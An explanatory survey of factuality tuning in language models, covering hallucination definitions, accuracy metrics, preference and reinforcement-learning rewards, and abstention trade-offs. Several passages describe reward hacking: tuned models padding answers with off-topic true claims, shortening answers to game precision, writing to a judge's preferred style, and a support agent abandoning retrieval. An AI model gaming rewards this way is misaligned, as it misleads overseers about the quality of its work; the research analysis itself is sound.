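# Factuality tuning in language models: costs to other abilities, and whether gains transfer

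## What factuality tuning is and how factual accuracy is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes generate false statements. Factuality tuning means changing how a model is trained or run so that it states fewer falsehoods. Some developers retrain the model on fact-checked answers. Others leave the model unchanged and put a search result before each question. The natural comparison in both cases is the untuned model, which is the same model without the retraining or search results.

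A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the relevant evidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Errors like this have more than one cause. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model has little basis for an answer if the date appeared once or never in its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for facts like this, which follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most tests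 give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that declines to answer when uncertain. Other errors come from learning the training text too well. Models repeat popular misconceptions because people wrote them down so often, and *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these errors imitative falsehoods.

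Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination, and *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the field has no single operational definition. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might count that answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on open-ended questions might not, because it is true. A claim such as "reduces hallucinations by 40%" therefore means little unless its author states what counted as the truth, how much of that truth the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

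### Accuracy, faithfulness, honesty and calibration

People often confuse factual accuracy with three other properties, including faithfulness. A statement is factually accurate if it matches the world, and faithful if it matches a document the model was given. The two often fail together. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives an example in which an article reports that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. The model's summary says the FDA rejected it, which is both unfaithful to the article and false.

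Faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy can also conflict. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describes a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question that asks who holds it today. An answer that copies the name is faithful but wrong, and the passage does not support the correct answer. This is a problem for tuning because a method that makes a model rely more on its documents will raise both faithfulness and factual error on the same question when a document contains a wrong date.

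Some work, such as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), treats both failures as subtypes of hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that conflicts with the training data or the prompt, and treats plain factual error as a separate matter. Its example is a model whose training data stops in September 2023 and which, when asked at the end of 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, names Tokyo. The answer is false because it is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so only the broader definition counts it as a hallucination. *HalluLens* separates the two problems with good reason, since their remedies differ. A model that declines to answer avoids inventing a fact but still lacks the correct one, which a search result can supply.

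A model is honest when what it states matches what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, without pressure. In each of the benchmark's 1,500 cases, one prompt gives the model an incentive to state something false, other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally, and a program compares the answers. A model that gives a wrong date it believes is correct is inaccurate but honest. Among 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are no longer current, but the result shows that accuracy can improve without any gain in honesty.

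A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If a perfectly calibrated model says it is 75% sure of its answers to a batch of questions, it gets 75% of them right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested calibration in two ways, by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage and by asking the same question a hundred times to see how often the most common answer recurred. The models of that time consistently overstated their confidence when asked for a number. Calibration does not require much knowledge, since a model that is right 10% of the time and states 10% confidence is well calibrated despite its poor accuracy.

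### The main kinds of intervention

The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts. Gekhman and colleagues, cited by Bang and colleagues, found that fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it can encourage it to hallucinate. One response is to train the model on its own answers, as FLAME does for fact-seeking prompts. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retested FLAME and four other methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*

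Preference tuning trains a model on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks one as better. The label records human taste in ordinary chatbot training, but in factuality tuning it can come from a fact-checker, so that the response with the larger share of supported claims is marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other, with larger adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single responses labeled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs.

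Reinforcement learning replaces labels with a reward, a number that measures how good an outcome was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many trials it does more of whatever earned points. For a language model, the action is a whole response, and in factuality tuning an automatic checker can compute the reward by looking up the claims in that response. Two common algorithms for this training are PPO and GRPO. The exact reward formula matters a good deal because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including behavior that does not serve its purpose, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

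The usual brake on such drift is the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure of distance behind it). Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

where the KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those it started with. To estimate it, a program samples responses from the model in training, takes the logarithm of each response's probability under that model, subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, and averages the differences. A response that has gone from a probability of 0.2 to 0.4 contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A large β keeps the model close to home and a small one lets it chase the reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty holds the model to the range of text on which the reward is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.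 DPO has the same β inside its formula. So β bears directly on what tuning costs: it limits how much of the model's previous behaviour training can overwrite.

Abstention training teaches a model to decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". It uses existing training methods. Developers can include refusals in the fine-tuning examples, or give a higher reward for declining than for a wrong answer.

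The other interventions leave the trained model unchanged and act while it runs. Decoding methods adjust the scores that the model gives each candidate for the next piece of text, before one is chosen. Context-aware decoding, for instance, runs the model with and without a supplied passage and boosts the words that the passage made more likely. DoLa compares the predictions of the model's last layer with those of an earlier one. Steering changes the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, typically by adding a fixed vector in a direction that researchers have associated with true statements. Retrieval searches a document collection or the web and places the results in the prompt. Related methods check a finished draft and fix the claims that fail the check.

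Retrieval differs somewhat from the other methods because it gives the model new evidence. Decoding changes, steering and most preference tuning change how the model uses information it already has. Huang points out, about a related technique, that asking one model the same question many times can expose disagreement, but agreement among its answers is not independent evidence that they are correct.

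### Scoring short answers

A short-form task asks for one brief answer. The standard example is SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI to measure recall of isolated facts. Each of its 4,326 questions has a single answer that should not change over time. To make the test hard, the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong.

A second language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is also incorrect, because the part about van Dijk contradicts the reference answer even though it is hedged. "I don't know" and advice to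 look it up both count as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses themselves and disagreed with the automatic grader on two.

Because of the third grade, one number is no longer enough to describe a model. One score is the share of all questions answered correctly. Another is the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which a model can raise by attempting fewer. The share of questions it attempts is its coverage. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65%. GPT-4o got more of all the questions right (38.2% against 28.9%) but also more of them wrong (60.8% against 36.1%), and Claude was right more often when it did answer (44.5% against 38.0%). Which model was more factual depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person asking. SimpleQA's headline figure, the harmonic mean of the two accuracy scores, put GPT-4o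 slightly ahead, at 38.4 to 35.0. A fixed penalty for wrong answers would make explicit the tradeoff between answering more questions and making fewer errors. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later version of the test, keeps the same three grades and the same mean.

TruthfulQA, an older benchmark, uses 817 questions on subjects from health to conspiracy theories to test whether a model repeats common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. As they note, a model that answers "No comment" to everything would be perfectly truthful, so they also score informativeness. In 2021 the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for the human baseline. Bang and colleagues judge the test saturated because its questions are now in training data, so that gap no longer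 means much. They also found mistakes in its reference answers.

### Scoring long answers

Long-form answers are scored claim by claim, because a biography or an explanation contains dozens of claims, some true and some not, and a single grade would lose most of that detail. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies, broke each one into atomic facts (short statements with one piece of information apiece), checked every fact against Wikipedia, and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 such facts, and the model scored 58%. FActScore biographies remain a standard test of how accurately a model describes people, both famous and obscure.

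The FActScore figure is a claim precision. With T for the number of claims in a response and S for the number that the evidence supports,

P = S/T

and its weakness is easy to see. A model that writes less, and sticks to what it is surest of, scores higher. Min and colleagues say as much, and one of their own findings shows how little effort this takes. In every model they tested, facts that came later in a biography were wrong more often than facts that came early. Simply stopping sooner should thus raise the average precision of a model that has learned nothing at all. Refusals help too, because FActScore leaves out any prompt that a model declines.

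The standard repair is to add recall. Nobody can list every true thing that a good answer might contain, so the usual definition sets a target number of supported claims, K, and gives full marks to any response that reaches it:

R = min(1, S/K)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either one is low. A response with no supported claims scores zero.

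VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses this score to measure factual accuracy across many kinds of long answer, from biographies to replies to history questions. Unlike FActScore, it extracts only checkable claims, which leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. It searches Google for each claim, and a language model then decides whether the results support it. "Unsupported" claims include those the evidence doesn't settle, as well as false ones. When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest.

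Papers define K differently. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that all the models under test produce in a given domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on long-form factuality, describes it as the median number of supported claims, which is a lower target. The same response can therefore receive different scores in different papers.

### A worked example

Suppose an untuned model writes a biography with 30 claims, 12 of them supported, and after tuning it writes one with 10 claims, 8 of them supported. The untuned figures are realistic. Amatya and colleagues, who used K = 20, found that biographies from the untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, averaged 27.6 claims, of which 12.0 were supported.

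| | Claims (T) | Supported (S) | Unsupported | Precision | Recall at K = 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 30 | 12 | 18 | 12/30 = 0.40 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0.48 |
| After tuning | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0.53 |

Precision doubles, but recall falls by a third because the number of supported facts drops from twelve to eight. F1@20, which combines precision and recall, rises slightly, so the tuning worked by that measure.

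That verdict depends on K, which reflects a judgment about how much a biography should contain. As long as S does not exceed K, the formula simplifies to F1@K = 2S/(T + K), which gives 24/(30 + K) before tuning and 16/(10 + K) after. The two scores are equal at K = 30. The tuned model scores higher below that value, and the untuned model scores higher above it. At K = 40, for example, the scores are 0.34 before tuning and 0.32 after.

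The numbers also do not show that the model knows anything new. An editor could turn the first row into the second by deleting sixteen unsupported claims and four supported ones. That is surely worthwhile for a medical leaflet, but it may not be for a first sketch that an expert will check anyway. A report that gives only the change in precision, from 0.40 to 0.80, omits the loss of supported claims.

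Any such gain raises the question of what the model lost in exchange. Here the loss was detail, but it could also be willingness to answer, variety, or some ability that the test did not measure. A second question is whether the gain transfers to topics, datasets and kinds of task that the tuning did not use. If it does not, a model that has learned to write short, safe biographies may be no more reliable about chemistry, or about a question with a one-word answer. When Wei and colleagues released SimpleQA, they left open whether getting better at short answers makes a model any better at long ones.

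## How rewards for long answers affect length, detail and helpfulness

During training, a model can learn to raise the precision of its biographies by leaving out claims. How often this happens depends on how developers choose the better of two answers or calculate the reward for a single answer. FactTune, an early method, mostly avoided the problem.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, designed their method to work without human labels. They had a small model, Llama-1-7B, write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. FActScore rated each biography against Wikipedia, and any two biographies of the same person with different scores became a preference pair for DPO, giving up to 45 pairs per person. A second version, which didn't use Wikipedia, turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from the model, and used the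 share that agreed to estimate how likely the claim was to be true.

The test used 59 people who did not appear in training. After FactTune, Llama-2-7B wrote more correct claims per biography (an average of 17.1, compared with 12.2 after supervised fine-tuning alone) and fewer incorrect ones (2.0, compared with 5.2). The version without Wikipedia reduced errors almost as much, to 2.1, but correct claims fell to 11.3. In the older Llama-1, the same version reduced correct claims by nearly a quarter, from 13.8 to 10.6.

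GPT-4 rated the tuned answers as less conversational in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. These samples are small, but Tian and colleagues noticed the same change when they read the answers. The tuned answers had simpler sentences and fewer casual phrases, and one biography gave accurate facts out of chronological order. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) objected in *FLAME* that this work had overlooked how tuning affects a model's general ability to follow instructions.

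### Why true training examples can cause errors

Lin and colleagues began with a pilot study in which Llama-2-7B wrote biographies. Wikipedia supported 39.1% of the claims, or 55.4% when the model could look up documents first. Yet a model fine-tuned on the aided biographies scored 35.7%, lower than one fine-tuned on the unaided biographies (37.9%). When DPO used the aided biographies as the preferred answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers, the score fell to 23.5%, and each biography contained 34.9 wrong claims on average. The score rose, to 41.6%, only when both answers in each pair came from the unaided model and FActScore picked the better one.

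The likely explanation is that the aided biographies contained facts the model did not know. Training on them taught it to produce specific dates and places even when it had no basis for them.

Gekhman and colleagues isolated this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying the proportion of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than familiar ones, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. How well a model already knows a fact also matters. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024), Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan found that fine-tuning on well-known facts improved accuracy, while fine-tuning on poorly learned ones made a model fail questions it could otherwise answer.

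According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that when a model cannot answer a question, it imitates the responses to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those responses were confident and detailed, the model guesses confidently and in detail. Cautious responses to unfamiliar questions should likewise teach it caution.

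FLAME applies this lesson to a general-purpose assistant. The model first sorts instructions into those that call for facts, such as a short history of coffee, and those that do not, such as a story about a pig on the moon. Supervised fine-tuning uses the model's own answers for factual instructions and human-written answers for the rest. DPO then trains the model on pairs of answers to all instructions, ranked by helpfulness, and on pairs of answers to factual instructions, ranked by the share of claims that a checker finds correct.

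Lin and colleagues compared the effects of helpfulness pairs and factuality pairs on Llama-2-70B. Ordinary DPO on helpfulness pairs raised the number of correct claims per biography from 21.1 to 24.6, but wrong claims rose more, from 26.8 to 35.0. Training on factuality pairs alone reduced wrong claims to 23.9 and correct claims to 19.8. It also produced biographies 22% shorter than those from ordinary DPO. On the 805 general instructions of AlpacaEval, a judge model rated the factuality-only model's answers better than the ordinary DPO model's in 40.8% of comparisons.

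FLAME, which uses both, made 25.9 correct and 28.5 wrong claims and won 51.2% of the same comparisons. It made about a fifth fewer errors than ordinary DPO with no loss of detail or helpfulness, but more errors than training with factuality pairs alone. The sorting step raised the win rate to 51.7%, from 46.8% in a variant that applied factuality pairs to every instruction, including requests for stories. Amatya and colleagues retested both FLAME and the reward described next.

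### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new answers, which gives it many more chances to stumble on a loophole. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward with the loopholes in mind. With S supported claims out of T, as before, it is

R = S/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·B

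where B is 1 if a judge model finds the answer better than the untuned model's own answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Suppose the reward were precision alone. An answer with 10 claims, all supported, earns 10/11, or 0.91. An answer with 40 claims, 36 of them supported, earns 36/41, or 0.88, although it tells the reader 26 more true things. The detail term can reverse that order. With λ = 0.1 it adds 0.24 to the short answer and 0.36 to the long one, for totals of 1.15 and 1.24. The logarithm makes each extra fact worth less than the one before. (The 1 added to T is there to avoid division by zero, but it also favours length a little, since a single true claim earns only 0.5.)

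Neither of these terms depends on the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. An answer like this with 20 true claims and no false ones scores 20/21, or 0.95, for precision, while a direct answer with 18 true claims out of 20 scores 18/21, or 0.86. If the judge prefers the direct answer, a relevance weight of μ = 0.1 raises its score to 0.96, slightly above the off-topic answer. The bonus therefore offsets a precision loss of only about 0.1, and if answering directly lowers precision by more than that, changing the subject still earns a higher reward.

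Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six long-form benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the tuned model's answer to the untuned model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
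| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone increased detail here, with supported claims rising from 23.5 to 30.0, but it made the answers less relevant. Adding the detail term improved both precision and detail but made the answers worse, because the model filled them with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. This model would have ranked best in the table if judged by precision alone.

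Chen and colleagues set λ to zero for their main model, so it learned only from precision and relevance. Its win rate averaged 54.4%, ranging from 65.2% on LongFact, a set of questions about specific objects and concepts, to 47.1% on the hard part of a benchmark called Factory. Training rewarded the model for winning much the same comparison, although with a weaker judge, so the win rate is not an independent check on helpfulness, and no people rated the answers. The same team also trained a DPO model on pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%, to stop it from learning to be brief. Its precision (67.8%) was nearly the same as the main model's, but its win rate was 37.8%, so controlling length did not protect helpfulness.

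Later rewards also balance several terms. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a penalty for excessive length and a score from a model of human preferences. *KuaFu* (2026), a system that answers questions about long records of user behaviour, penalises omission as well as fabrication. On 1,000 test questions, fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5% while completeness stayed almost unchanged, at 91.5%. The model received a compressed version of the record, so its task was easier than writing a biography from memory.

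*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that almost stopped consulting its knowledge base in early runs with a claim-level F1 reward. The remedy was a bonus of 0.2 × p × q, where p is the precision of the answer and q measures how well the agent retrieved the sections it needed, with the total reward capped at 1. This modestly reduced hallucinations. Doubling the weight to 0.4 raised the hallucination rate to 30.7%, possibly because of the cap. An agent with full retrieval and 80% precision reaches the cap at an F1 of 0.84 under the smaller weight and 0.68 under the larger one, and a higher F1 then adds nothing to its reward.

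### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, drops the weighted sum. Its reward, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), is 1 if the retrieved evidence contradicts nothing in the response and 0 otherwise. A response with thirty claims therefore gets 0 whether the evidence contradicts one of them or all thirty.

To compute the reward, a program stores up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance. A verifier model, Qwen3-32B, then checks the whole response for contradictions with eight passages from those pages. The reward doesn't depend on the number of claims, so adding easy ones doesn't raise it, and each added claim is another chance to fail. But there is no penalty for leaving things out, and a false claim passes if the passages don't cover it.

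The argument that such a reward leaves other abilities intact rests on the KL penalty. For a prompt x, training maximises

Σ π(y|x)·r(x, y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z. Put this in place of r, and the quantity to maximise becomes

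β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are the same, so the best possible model is π*.

Under the binary reward, exp(r/β) takes only two values: e^(1/β) for a response that passes and 1 for a response that fails. If a and b both pass, the factor cancels:

π*(a|x)/π*(b|x) = π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x)

So the ideal tuned model chooses among error-free responses exactly as the untuned model did, with the same preferences in style, structure and subject. The conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* adds this guarantee as a theoretical result. A reward based on precision doesn't preserve these preferences. It boosts an answer that scores 0.95 more than one that scores 0.90, so even among good answers the probabilities shift towards the highest-scoring ones, which may be the blandest.

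The guarantee does not cover length, because short answers are more often free of errors. For example, if a model writes a 5-claim biography half the time and a 30-claim biography the other half, and each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, the short version is error-free 59% of the time (0.9^5) and the long one 4% (0.9^30). The formula for π* gives the following shares of all responses.

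| Response | Untuned | Tuned, β = 0.5 | Tuned, β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no errors | 29.5% | 72.2% | 93.3% |
| Short, with errors | 20.5% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Long, no errors | 2.1% | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| Long, with errors | 47.9% | 15.8% | 0% |

Error-free short answers outnumber error-free long ones by about 14 to 1 in every column, as the theory requires. But the share of all answers that are long falls from half to 21%, and then to under 7%, even though the reward has no term for length. The average biography in the last column has 6.7 claims, all correct, while the untuned model's average was 17.5 claims, about 15.8 of them correct.

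### What the all-or-nothing reward did in practice

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers. Hallucination in the table is the share of claims that are unsupported, averaged over biographies and a second long-form test weighted towards obscure subjects. AlpacaEval is a win rate against a fixed reference model, adjusted for the judge's bias towards longer answers. The last column averages ten benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, including AlpacaEval.

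| Training | Hallucination (%) | AlpacaEval | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3-8B | 61.9 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, general quality reward | 65.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

A general quality reward, in which a judge model scores the whole answer, increased hallucination, as helpfulness pairs did in FLAME. The judge gave more weight to elaboration than to accuracy. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised its score by only 0.1. The VeriScore reward cut hallucination by a third but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, as the model learned to write in generalities. Binary RAR cut hallucination slightly more and lowered the AlpacaEval score by less than a point.

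Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. That is far better than the invented example above, probably because real claims are not equally risky. A model that has some sense of which claims are doubtful can drop those and keep the rest. F1@20, calculated from these averages, rises from 0.35 to 0.51, and K would have to be nearly 700 before the untuned model scored higher.

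For short questions, the reward is also 1 when the model admits that it is unsure. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure entities, the tuned model abstained 55.2% of the time when it was free to do so, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, against 20.2% before tuning, so the training had not erased any knowledge. But the model did withhold some of what it knew when it could abstain. It then answered 18.0% of all questions correctly (40.2% of the 44.8% it attempted), down from about 20.4% before tuning. The tuned model therefore gave far fewer wrong answers but also slightly fewer right ones, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile is a question for the theory of abstention.

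The lay summary of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* makes the stronger claims that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers" and that the tuned model is equally capable at coding, maths and following instructions. There are good reasons to discount both claims somewhat.

The researchers used the ten benchmarks to decide when to stop training, so the scores are not independent evidence. Training ended if the score on any benchmark fell by more than 10%. This made a large loss on those tests unlikely to appear in the results, whatever the reward did, and nothing comparable protected abilities that the tests do not measure. Some small losses remain, though they may be noise. IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys exact formatting instructions, fell from 87.2 to 85.2, and in the smaller Qwen3-4B the ten-benchmark average fell from 58.7 to 58.2. The stopping rule also complicates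 the comparison with VeriScore. The VeriScore run ended after about 1,000 steps to limit the damage, while the others typically ran for 2,000. Longer training may therefore explain some of Binary RAR's small lead in hallucination, but it can't explain its large lead on AlpacaEval.

The researchers' own experiments contradict the claim about short answers. With the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.001, the model quickly learned the shortcut of writing brief, uninformative responses, which rarely contradicted anything, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The binary reward therefore discourages padding, but it needs a well-chosen KL penalty to prevent overly short answers.

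The formula for π* doesn't predict this difference. At β = 0.003 the factor e^(1/β) is about 10^145, so at either setting the ideal model would almost never produce a response that failed the check, and the two ideal models would be practically identical. The exact exponent means little, because training software often rescales rewards. But the two real models behaved very differently, which suggests that training stops well short of the ideal and that the KL penalty mainly affects how the model changes along the way. A theorem about the ideal model is therefore weak assurance about a real one.

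The gain in factuality looks solid. The verifier used in training flagged only contradictions, while the test counted every unsupported claim as an error, so the model could not have scored well by learning to make claims that no document mentions. The binary reward also seems to matter. When the researchers replaced it with a 0–10 rating from the same verifier, the model learned to write in the style the verifier rated highly. When they rewarded the share of claims that no evidence contradicted, the model wrote true but less relevant statements, as in the Leon Wildes biography. For Qwen3-8B, the conference version reports relative reductions of 39.3% in long-form hallucination and 54.4% in short-form, which agree with the figures above. It also extends the tests to other widely used models.

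### Correcting preference labels

Reinforcement learning with a live checker takes a lot of computation, and a method that needs less may keep most of the benefit. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary collection of preference pairs, in which the preferred answer is sometimes the false one. In its example, a judge prefers a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the single word "Canberra".

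The method, F-DPO, modifies DPO by first labelling every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. For every pair that then has a factual preferred answer and a hallucinated rejected one, it subtracts a margin, λ, from the quantity that DPO tries to increase, which is the logarithm of how much the tuned model has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. In ordinary DPO, the training push weakens once the odds have moved in the right direction. With λ = 100, the value used in the main tests, it weakens only once they have moved by a factor of around e^100, which does not happen in practice. Pairs in which both answers are factual, or both hallucinated, go through ordinary DPO, so the data still contains the usual preferences about style and helpfulness.

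Chaduvula and colleagues used F-DPO to tune seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10, with scores below 5 counted as hallucinations. On held-out prompts from the same collection, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. Six of the seven models improved, but Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%, so the abstract's claim that F-DPO consistently improves on the untuned models is not quite right.

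On AlpacaEval prompts, which come from outside the training collection, the average helpfulness score held or rose in six of the seven models. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, gained the most, from 7.30 to 7.60, while several others changed by only a few hundredths of a point. Only Qwen3-8B's score fell, from 8.21 to 8.00, and the share of its answers that the judge found inadequate rose from 4% to 6%. Chaduvula and colleagues interpret this as a local trade-off, in which the model with the largest cut in hallucination lost a little helpfulness in exchange. Their own figures make that interpretation doubtful, because Qwen3-8B's factuality score on the same AlpacaEval prompts also fell, from 8.48 to 8.33.

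F-DPO's labelling may help to explain why helpfulness held up elsewhere. The instructions to the labelling model define a hallucinated answer broadly enough to include one that is vague, incomplete or missing critical facts. A model trained on these labels learns to be thorough as well as accurate, so the factuality labels partly measure helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini did both the labelling and the final scoring, so the tuned models may also have learned to produce the kind of answer it scores highly. Its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers, which supports its use as a judge in general but doesn't rule this out.

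The same looseness affects the paper's suggestion that factuality tuning also makes a model better at refusing harmful requests. The evidence is two examples. In one, a user asks for a guide to breaking into an agency's encrypted communications. The model trained with ordinary DPO goes along with the request and gets a factuality score of 1, while the F-DPO model declines the harmful part and gets a 9. The first answer contains hardly any factual claims to check, so its low score seems to reflect its ethics.

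## How training a model to decline questions trades answers for accuracy

A model that declines questions it would probably get wrong is right more often on the questions it answers, even if it has learned nothing new. Part of Binary RAR's gain on PopQA came from declining questions in this way. Declining raises accuracy only if the model's confidence at least partly predicts which of its answers are right.

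Suppose an untuned model answers 100 questions, with 95% confidence in 20 answers, 60% in 30 and 10% in the other 50. If it is perfectly calibrated, it gets 19, 18 and 5 right, respectively. The table shows what happens if tuning teaches it to decline some questions and changes nothing else. The last two columns show scores that deduct 1 or 9 points for each wrong answer.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when attempted | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
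|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 42 | 58 | 0 | 42% | 42 | −16 | −480 |
| Decline 50 at random | 21 | 29 | 50 | 42% | 21 | −8 | −240 |
| Decline the 50 least certain | 37 | 13 | 50 | 74% | 37 | 24 | −80 |
| Answer only the 20 surest | 19 | 1 | 80 | 95% | 19 | 18 | 10 |

Declining the 50 least certain questions removes 45 wrong answers and 5 correct ones. Declining the next 30 is a worse trade, removing 12 wrong answers and 18 correct ones. Forced-answer accuracy, the accuracy when the model must answer every question, stays at 42% throughout. Declining questions at random also halves the number of wrong answers, so a drop in wrong answers doesn't by itself show that a model has learned which questions to decline.

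### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

With no penalty for errors, answering every question scores highest in the table, because a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive for the persistence of hallucinations. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

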